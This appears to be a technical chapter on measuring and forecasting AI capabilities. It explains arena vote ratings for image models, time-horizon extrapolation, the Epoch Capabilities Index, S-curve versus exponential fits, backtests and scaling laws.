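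Before relying on an automatic scorer, an evaluator should have people grade a sample of pictures from the newest models. Suppose people and the scorer disagree on 40 pictures out of 200. By the formula used earlier for two coding models on the same tasks, the standard error of the gap between the human and automatic pass rates is $\sqrt{40}/200$, or about 3 points. A sample of that size would easily have revealed GenEval's 17.7-point error on Nano Banana. If the gap is large, the evaluator needs a newer scorer and should also use it to rescore the old models' pictures, so that the change of scorer isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

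## Ranking image models by human votes

An arena asks people which of two pictures they prefer, instead of using an automatic scorer. *GenAI Arena*, by Jiang, Ku and colleagues, describes an early one, which began collecting votes in February 2024. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models each generate a picture, and the user picks the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The models stay anonymous, and a vote doesn't count if the user knows which models made the pictures. The site computes an arena rating for each model from these votes.

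### From votes to ratings

A raw win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arenas correct for this with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each image model a single rating $R$. The chance that a voter prefers model $i$ to model $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings, $d=R_i-R_j$:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it maximises

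$$\sum_{i\neq j}W_{ij}\,\log P(i\text{ beats }j)$$

A tie counts as half a win for each side. Many sites call the resulting score an Elo rating, after the system for ranking chess players. Chess ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once.

On 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) ranked an OpenAI model first with 1264 points, followed by two Google models with 1235 each and a Black Forest Labs model with 1168. The table lists only the makers, but judging by the dates when models joined, these were probably GPT-Image-1.5, two versions of Nano Banana Pro, and FLUX.2 [max]. OpenAI's model led the Google models by 29 points. Since $10^{-29/400}$ is 0.846, it should win $1/1.846$, or 54%, of its votes against either of them. Its 96-point lead over the fourth model corresponds to a win rate of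 63%. Each of the top three ratings had a margin of error of 7 points or less. If the errors are independent, the 29-point lead could be off by about 10 points either way, which puts the win rate between 53% and 56%.

The formula also predicts votes for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should get 76% of the votes against C. Real preferences can break this rule. For example, C might draw better portraits than A but worse posters, and a single rating per model can't represent that.

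### The rankings in late 2026

On 29 November 2026, Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, ranked 88 models on prompts in its Art category, using 953,510 votes. The last column gives the share of votes that the leader should win against each model.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1422 | – |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | 1418 | 51% |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7 (Microsoft) | 1376 | 57% |
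| 5 | GPT-Image-2 | 1375 | 57% |
| 8 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1331 | 63% |
| 9 | Seedream 5.5 | 1307 | 66% |
| 13 | Nano Banana 2.1 | 1274 | 70% |

The first two models are effectively tied. Distinguishing a 4-point lead from an even split would take about 30,000 votes comparing them directly.

Arena also reports that the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, has 86% of the leader's score. This percentage has no useful meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it without changing the predicted win rates. The gap between the two models is about 200 points, which means Qwen-Image-2.1 would win roughly 24% of votes against the leader.

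Results for art don't necessarily hold for all prompts. Arena's overall ranking of 3 June 2026 put GPT-Image-2 first with a score of 1384, ahead of a model from Reve with 1280 and one from Google with 1269. That ranking predates GPT-Image-2.5.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a second large arena. Arena's users write their own prompts, while Artificial Analysis has people write prompts to cover ten uses, such as advertising and interface design, and nine abilities, such as lighting and anatomy, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Each combination of use and ability has equal weight. The company screens its voters and gives them short hints about what to look for. OpenAI's models took the top three places in this arena too, with GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first with a score of 1195.

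### Comparing ratings from different dates

Votes determine only the differences between ratings, so each site has to choose a reference point for its scale. Artificial Analysis fixes the model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000. An unchanged model's rating can therefore shift when the pool of models changes. On Arena, GPT-Image-1.5 had 1264 points in December 2025 and 1242 in June 2026. GPT-Image-2 had 1384 points in the June table, so the correct measure of the improvement is 142 points, because both June ratings come from the same fit. Subtracting GPT-Image-1.5's December rating instead would give 120.

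Changing the voters and prompts can change the gaps between models' ratings as well as shift the whole scale. In an earlier table based on votes from the public, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-Image-2 at 1339 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 at 1265. In the newer table, which uses screened voters and new prompts, they are rated 1171 and 1020. The gap between them grew from 74 points to 151, which a shift in the scale alone would not have caused.

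To measure progress over several years, a site has to keep old models in the pool and collect votes that link them to new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* includes OpenAI's models back to DALL-E 2:

| Model | Released | Rating | Share of votes against the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | 542 | – |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | 79% |
| GPT-Image-1 | April 2025 | 1010 | 79% |
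| GPT-Image-1.5 | December 2025 | 1105 | 63% |
| GPT-Image-2 | April 2026 | 1171 | 59% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1195 | 53% |

The formula gives GPT-Image-2.5 a 98% chance of beating DALL-E 2 in a comparison. Midjourney v6 led the arena at its launch, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, but now ranks 115th of 165 models.

These ratings measure how the old models perform on recent prompts, in which users often request things that nobody expected of an image model in 2022, such as infographics. The gap between DALL-E 2 and its successors would probably be smaller on prompts from its own time. Ratings also measure how consistently people prefer one model to another, not how much better its pictures are. If a new model made every picture slightly sharper and every voter noticed, it would win every vote and gain hundreds of points.

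### What votes reward and miss

Voters can favour the better-looking picture over the more accurate one. In Artificial Analysis' ranking, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst leads Nano Banana Pro by 95 points, which means winning 63% of votes. But on GenOlympiad, Nano Banana Pro followed prompts more accurately, while GPT-Image-2.5 was rated higher for beauty. The two tests use different prompts, so comparing them can't prove that looks decided the votes. However, voters can see at a glance which picture is prettier, while checking accuracy can take patience, for example when it means adding up 23 dice. Artificial Analysis tries to counter this with hints and a minimum viewing time before each vote.

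A model's rating also depends on who votes. On 29 April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that GPT-Image-2 led Arena's ranking by more than 240 points, the largest lead in its history. A week later, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site updated the model's rating to reflect Arena's full user base. By 3 June the lead over Google's best model was 115 points, which lowers the expected win rate from 80% to 66%. Arena hasn't published how much of the drop came from the wider group of voters, but a rating from a model's first week deserves caution. Since September 2025, the site has marked ratings from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

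Arena analyzed more than 4 million prompts and found some that are poor tests of image models, such as requests for a plain-text résumé, a video, or changes to a picture the user hadn't uploaded. Votes on such prompts are close to random, and random votes pull all the ratings together. Suppose one model wins 80% of non-random votes, which corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points. If 15% of all votes are random, its win rate falls to $0.85\times0.8+0.15\times0.5=75.5\%$, and its apparent lead falls to 196 points. In February 2026, Arena began to filter out noisy prompts, about 15% of the total. As expected, the ratings of strong models rose and those of weak models fell, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

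Easy prompts have much the same effect. If both models can draw a cat on a sofa well, voters choose by taste. Every month, Artificial Analysis looks for prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance and marks them for removal. This keeps the ranking sensitive to improvements, but it also makes the ratings overstate the difference a user would notice on everyday requests.

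Along with the filter, Arena introduced separate rankings for seven categories of prompt: commercial design, 3D, cartoons and fantasy, photorealism, art, portraits and text rendering. About 43% of prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D, so photorealism has far more influence on the overall rating than 3D does. In January 2026 GPT-Image-1.5 ranked first overall, but Nano Banana Pro ranked above it for 3D. Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall and 6th for portraits. Improvement varies by category too. In August Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported gains over the company's previous model of 79 points overall and 91 points in text rendering.

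### Models that predict votes

Because votes take time and money to collect, researchers also train models to predict them. Such a preference model takes a prompt and an image and outputs a score. Training adjusts the model until the images people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on human choices between pairs of generated images, where guessing would be right half the time. VisionReward agreed with people on 66.4% of choices. UnifiedReward agreed on 64.2% when it scored each image separately and 67.0% when it saw both together. Qwen3-VL 8B, a general vision-language model without this training, improved from 49.1% to 60.5% when it saw both together.

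An accuracy of 67% is better than it sounds, because people disagree with one another. Always picking the stronger of two models 96 points apart would predict only 63% of votes correctly. A weak judge can also produce a good ranking if its errors are random. Suppose people prefer one model's pictures 64% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 67% of pairs, whichever picture they chose. The judge will then pick the stronger model's picture about 55% of the time. This shrinks the model's lead from 100 points to about 33, but with enough comparisons the ranking will still be correct. More comparisons won't help if the judge consistently favors one model's style.

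For image editing, Li, Qu and colleagues compared AI judges' rankings with Arena's. On one set of prompts, the rank correlation was 0.86 when the judge compared pairs of pictures and 0.36 when it scored pictures one at a time. On their own prompts, it was 0.87 for basic edits but only 0.50 for edits that combine several source pictures. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on about a dozen models or fewer, but they suggest that AI judges are less reliable on more complicated edits.

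### ECHO

Both arenas and preference models depend on somebody thinking of the right prompts. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected over 35,000 prompts from social media posts about GPT-4o's image generator, using a method they call ECHO. For the original version of the study, which had about 31,000 prompts, they searched Twitter/X for posts about the generator and had a language model discard irrelevant ones. They also followed the replies, since people often write "prompt below" and put the prompt in the next post. The language model then extracted each prompt together with other users' comments on the result. After checking samples by hand, the researchers kept 848 prompts for new pictures and 710 that start from an existing picture.

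Many of these prompts ask for things that older benchmarks don't test, such as a product label in another language, a receipt with a given total, a photograph of the user in different clothes, or a scene from a new angle. The older editing benchmarks mostly contain simple instructions that many models can already follow, such as changing a background or a colour, so they understated GPT-4o's lead. On ECHO's editing prompts, the relative gap in performance between models was 3.2 times as large as on GEdit, an earlier benchmark.

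That multiple is probably too high. People tend to post their successes, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, so the collection favours prompts that GPT-4o handles well. The scoring is also weak. AI judges graded each picture separately, the method that did worse in *GenArena*, and their rankings correlated at only 0.05 to 0.12 with those of five human experts.

The comments led to more dependable findings, because the researchers could check several of the complaints without an AI judge. Users had complained that GPT-4o gave pictures a yellow tint and altered people's faces. Ge and colleagues measured the change in colour between the original and edited pictures, and GPT-4o had the largest shift of the eight systems they tested. Using a face-recognition network, they confirmed that it also preserved faces poorly. Votes on text-to-image prompts can't reveal altered faces, since the voters have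 no original to compare with the result. Because the posts lean towards GPT-4o's successes, the evidence of its faults is more convincing than the evidence of its lead.

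## Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters extrapolate from benchmark data by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it to a future date. They disagree mainly about which data to fit, which curve to use and how far ahead to trust it.

### From scores to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a quantity to extrapolate, preferably one with room to keep rising, such as the time horizon rather than a percentage. The forecaster then usually keeps only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out, because including the many small, cheap models would flatten the line even if progress at the frontier hadn't slowed. The drawback is that this selection favors models that scored too high by luck.

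The next step is to choose a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Fitting a curve usually means finding the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points.

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict well. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the earliest AI models, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a coding benchmark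 that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The data therefore support a speed-up but don't determine its shape, and the curves' forecasts diverge a lot within a few years. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on code and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically and train models on the results, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

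The last step is to state an interval that allows for error in the line and for the next model landing above or below it. Even this interval assumes that the trend won't change.

### Doubling-time arithmetic

The straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons is $\log_2 h = a + bt$, which makes the doubling time $T = 1/b$. Starting from a horizon $h_0$, the horizon after $t$ months and the wait for a target $h^*$ are

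$$h(t)=h_0\cdot 2^{t/T},\qquad t^*=T\log_2\frac{h^*}{h_0}$$

The horizon in November 2025 was about 5 hours, going by METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A 160-hour task, about a month of work, is 32 times as long, so the horizon would have to double five times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 16 hours | October 2028 |
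| 4.3 months (version 1.1, models since 2023) | 35 hours | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months (the November 2026 figure) | 50 hours | May 2027 |

The fastest and slowest rates give horizons that differ by a factor of three after one year, and target dates that differ by 17 months. An error in the starting point matters less for a distant target. If the true horizon in November 2025 was 10 hours instead of 5, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier.

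These dates are for a 50% success rate. With the slope from the earlier worked example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings behind it. Models would then reach an 80% success rate on 160-hour tasks in January 2028 if the horizon grows at the fastest rate, and in February 2030 at the slowest.

By late 2026 the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the slow line was far too low. METR's estimate of the 3.6-month figure already includes 2026 models, so this result doesn't test it independently.

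Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, repeated this exercise with METR's published series, which ends with models from April 2026. Using models since 2023, they project that the 50% horizon will reach 167 hours in September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Using models since 2019, they get November 2028, nine months after that interval ends. They computed their intervals by resampling the models, so the intervals don't cover the choice of starting year, which affects the date more here than the uncertainty they do cover.

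### Why percentage scores bend at the top

A benchmark score can't pass 100%, so a straight line through rising percentages eventually predicts the impossible. Real scores bend before that, even if the models keep improving at the same pace. The logistic curve that METR fits to task lengths describes this bend too, if each model has an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$:

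$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Suppose the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1. A model with ability 150 scores 50%. Models with abilities of 160, 170 and 180 score 73%, 88% and 95%, so equal gains in ability add 23, then 15, then 7 percentage points.

One remedy is to fit this logistic curve to the scores instead of a straight line. Equivalently, one can convert each score $s$ to its log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, and fit a straight line to those. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is as big a step as going from 50% to 68%. Some benchmarks need an adjustment first, because random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, for example, or because faulty tasks can put the highest achievable score below 100%.

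Converting scores to log-odds can't recover information that the benchmark no longer provides. If Claude Opus 5 had failed 10 tasks in SWE-bench Verified instead of 15, its log-odds would have increased by about as much as they would between scores of 50% and 60%. A difference of five tasks is a poor basis for a trend. Extending the series requires harder benchmarks and a way to link their scores to those from the old ones.

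### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which applies the formula above to all the scores at once. The data included 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and most models had not been tested on most of the benchmarks.

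Models tested on more than one benchmark provide the links between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. X's ability must be 10 points above the difficulty of the first and 10 below that of the second, so the second is 20 points harder. If model Y has been tested only on the second and scores 50%, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore 10 points better than X, and we would expect it to score 88% on the first benchmark. With real data the links never agree exactly, so software fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the total squared error.

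Like arena ratings, the scale needs fixed reference points, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The table shows some values from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
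| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the record to 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The newsletter gave the previous high as 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put that model at 166. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't, which may explain some of the difference.

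Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. When the index launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's version 1.1 gives for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the ratio comes from comparing the two series.

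The speed-up is harder to date precisely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the index rose by 90% in April 2024, while that of METR's horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues' test for speed-ups also found one in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The case for a real speed-up in 2024 therefore depends on several measures agreeing, and on the arrival of reasoning models as a plausible cause.

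A single index number also doesn't show which tasks a model is best at. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall index in Lee's comparison, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering benchmarks alone, 167 to 164. The software series is therefore the better one for forecasting code generation. The index is also an imperfect measure of performance at real work, because it is built from benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

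### Exponential or slowing?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data support a slowing curve at least as well as an exponential. Ge and colleagues summarise METR's case for the exponential in three points: a straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons very closely ($R^2=0.98$), linear and hyperbolic curves fit worse, and an S-shaped curve fitted to the data doesn't begin to slow until far in the future.

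Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had led METR's series up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The curve also fitted the measured horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge, because they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms. In a fit to minutes, a 10% miss on a 150-minute horizon counts 900 times as much as a 10% miss on a 5-minute one, so a handful of models from 2025 determine almost the whole shape of the curve. Logarithms seem the better choice here because the uncertainty in a horizon grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

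Data from before the inflection point could not have distinguished an S-curve from an exponential either. An S-curve looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling, and even at the inflection point it is only one doubling below the exponential it first followed. That gap is smaller than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, which spans 3.6 doublings.

After that point the two curves separate quickly, because an S-curve at its inflection point has already reached half its ceiling. METR measured o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and GPT-5, from August, at 138. An S-curve with its inflection point between those values in June has a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.6, released the following February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was above 5. The simple S-curve therefore failed almost at once, though Ge and colleagues had offered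 it to show how fragile the exponential was, not as a forecast.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Progress in the base model slows from November 2024, but reasoning keeps the total climbing until its inflection point in June 2026. On this view, the apparent exponential is a series of technologies that each level off, and growth continues only if new ones keep arriving. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

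The results from late 2026 don't look like a plateau. At METR's original rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from just under an hour in February 2025 to six or seven hours by September 2026. The reported figure of about a working week is several times higher, so the original trend also underestimated progress. These results don't refute the broader argument, because its supporters can say that another technology arrived in time. To make it testable, they would have to name in advance which technologies count and when each should level off.

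To tell whether growth is steady or slowing, METR would need to test the next year's leading models on one set of tasks, many of them much longer than the current horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double more than three times in a year. If it follows an S-curve and has passed the inflection point, it has less than one doubling left. Errors in the human times would mostly shift all the horizons together, so the gap of more than two doublings between these outcomes should be visible. Progress could also slow but remain exponential, with the doubling time returning to seven months.

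### Testing forecasts on what came later

A backtest measures how well a method would have done if someone had used it earlier. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to frontier models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and compared it with METR's measurements of the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, or nearly two doublings. At seven months per doubling, the typical model arrived about 13 months earlier than the trend predicted.

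The eight misses in the same direction are closer to one large error than to eight, because a single change of pace puts every later model above the old line. Ho and colleagues found the same kind of error when they extended the capability trend from September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared. They had deliberately chosen the least favourable date, but their forecast came out only slightly low. Both backtests are good evidence that extrapolating a trend can miss the effect of a new technique, but weak evidence that the next surprise will also be above the trend.

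A forecast made before the results came in is a fairer test. Epoch AI's September 2026 data include a projection of the index, with a central value of 168 for mid-November and a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's first score of 166 was almost exactly on the projected line for September. Fable 5.2's 174 was at the top of the interval. One result that high is no reason to abandon the trend, but a few more would suggest progress has sped up again.

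The evidence behind such forecasts is also limited. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a hand-picked set of 62 models and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon work. Any bias in METR's tasks or human completion times would therefore affect most of these results. Only seven models had both a published horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. Developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret, and METR had measured none of the open-weight models in the set.

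Costa also compared the two versions of METR's suite, using seven models with scores on both. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If the new version stretches the scale that much, the stretch alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, close to the 131 days that METR reported after the change. It would also make the backtest's median ratio of 3.6 about 2.9 on the old scale. Seven models are too few to measure the stretch precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 models.

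Costa asks forecasters to report the benchmark version, how they linked it to earlier versions, the scaffold and budget, how many of their data points share a source, and a backtest whose rules they fixed beforehand. Few published doubling times include all of this.

### Why images have no comparable trend line

Image generation has plenty of scores, but no long series measures the same thing throughout. GenEval covers 2023 to 2026, but it has saturated, and its detector failed to register much of the progress. Newer benchmarks such as GenOlympiad have only a few months of results. The ECI can't fill the gap either. Its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on pairwise votes. There is also no obvious counterpart to human working time, because the hours an illustrator needs for a picture are a poor predictor of whether a model will get it right.

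Artificial Analysis' ratings of OpenAI's image models are the closest thing to a trend line. They rose by about 150 points a year from DALL-E 2 in April 2022 to GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025. Over the next nine months, to GPT-Image-2.5, they rose by 90 points, or 120 a year. If the earlier pace returned, OpenAI's best model in September 2027 would win about 70% of votes against GPT-Image-2.5. This forecast covers only OpenAI's models rather than the best from any developer, and it predicts voters' preferences, which don't measure accuracy. The ratings could also rise more slowly just because voters find the remaining faults harder to see.

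A better series would use a fixed set of prompts, kept private so that developers can't train on them. The prompts would range from tasks that DALL-E 2 could manage to ones that no current model can. GenEval 2 suggests a possible unit, the number of requirements per prompt at which a model gets half of its pictures entirely right. Nano Banana met 84.4% of individual requirements, so if its errors were independent, it would score about four. Requirements that are harder individually, like those in GenOlympiad, would need their own difficulty ratings, which the ECI's method could estimate from the results.

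The evaluator would then run old and new models on the same prompts with the same settings, including any rewriting of the prompts. This is harder for old closed models because developers retire them. But a picture, unlike an agent's work on a live system, can still be fully graded after the model that made it is retired. An evaluator who saves several pictures per prompt from every model can score them again at any time.

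Such an archive also lets the evaluator replace a drifting scorer while keeping scores comparable over time. Costa's figures suggest planning for 20 to 30 models graded by both the old and new scorers, well above the eight in the study that measured GenEval's drift. With a few years of such scores, the steps used for code, including a backtest that hides the latest year, would also work for images.

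## Forecasting from computing power, data and algorithms

A trend line forecasts progress from time alone. Forecasters can also base a forecast on the computing power and data used to train a model and the efficiency of its algorithms. They first use a scaling law, which is a fitted formula, to predict the model's error from these inputs. They then have to predict from that error how well the model will do at tasks, which is much harder to do reliably.

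### The scaling law

For a language model, the error is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of such probabilities over every token in a text. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 50%.

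In its simplest form, the scaling law is

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-a}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. $E$ is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model gets, because a text never fully determines its next word. The forecaster trains a series of small models, fits $E$, $A$ and $a$ to their losses, and extends the curve to the large model.

If $a$ is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible part, $A\,C^{-a}$, by $10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible part takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much computing power. Steady gains therefore require computing power to grow exponentially.

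A longer version of the law separates the number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers in the network) from the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so a larger model must be trained on less data if the computing budget is fixed. The fitted scaling law gives the best balance between model size and data.

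*Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) fitted scaling laws to both code and ordinary language. Code had the lower loss, probably because strict syntax and common idioms make tokens easier to predict. Code models also gained more from extra parameters than models of ordinary language did, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at the sizes tested. But code models needed more data to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) fitted seven languages separately, from Python to Rust, and found that more data helped more than a larger model in all of them. The languages differed in how quickly the loss fell and in how hard they were to learn, so a law fitted to Python may not hold for Rust. Forecasts for code models have to include the supply of good code as well as chips.

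### Scaling laws for images

An image model's loss is the squared error in its prediction of the noise, or of something closely related. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of diffusion that mixes a picture $x_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\varepsilon$, and trains the network to predict the direction $\varepsilon-x_0$. The network was a transformer, the design that language models use. The loss fell smoothly with larger models and longer training. Models with a lower loss also did better in human preference ratings and on GenEval, where scores rose from 0.58 with 18 layers to 0.68 with 38.

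Later that year, Liang, He and colleagues confirmed the first step in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*. They fitted a power law to training runs of up to $6\times10^{18}$ operations and used it to predict the loss of a run of about $10^{21}$, more than 150 times as large. FID followed the same trend as the loss.

The link to GenEval has proved less reliable. Human ratings collected by Kamath and colleagues in 2025 showed that GenEval scores increasingly understate the quality of newer models, so a curve fitted to those scores would level off sooner than the models' actual performance. In Esser and colleagues' own results, further training on human preferences raised the largest model's score from 0.68 to 0.71, a gain that the original training loss could not have predicted. The loss is also an average over the whole picture, so drawing 34 objects instead of 35 barely changes it.

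### From error to task success

The second step has worked for code at least once. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. But the prediction covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve. Forecasters usually care more about tasks that today's models always fail, where every pass rate is zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

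Success on such tasks can arrive abruptly even when the error falls smoothly. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing is $p^n$:

| Success at each step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Someone testing only the fifty-step task would see almost no progress while the success rate per step, $p$, rose from 90% to 95%, then a sharp improvement as $p$ rose further. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which makes the improvement more gradual, but the forecaster still needs a good estimate of $p$.

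The loss doesn't show how often a model succeeds at each step of a programming task. It averages over every token, and most tokens in a program are routine, such as a closing bracket or a repeated variable name, while only a few may determine whether a step succeeds. If failures fell only in proportion to the reducible error, then with a scaling exponent of $a=0.05$, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% would take $10^{20}$ times the computing power. Coding models have become reliable with far smaller increases, so much of what makes them reliable has little effect on the loss.

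### Same loss, different ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed this loss as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts tasks, many of which a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

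The table lists some of the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies use different texts and units, so their losses can't be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
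| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3 the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it also comes from extra computation at the time of use, because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

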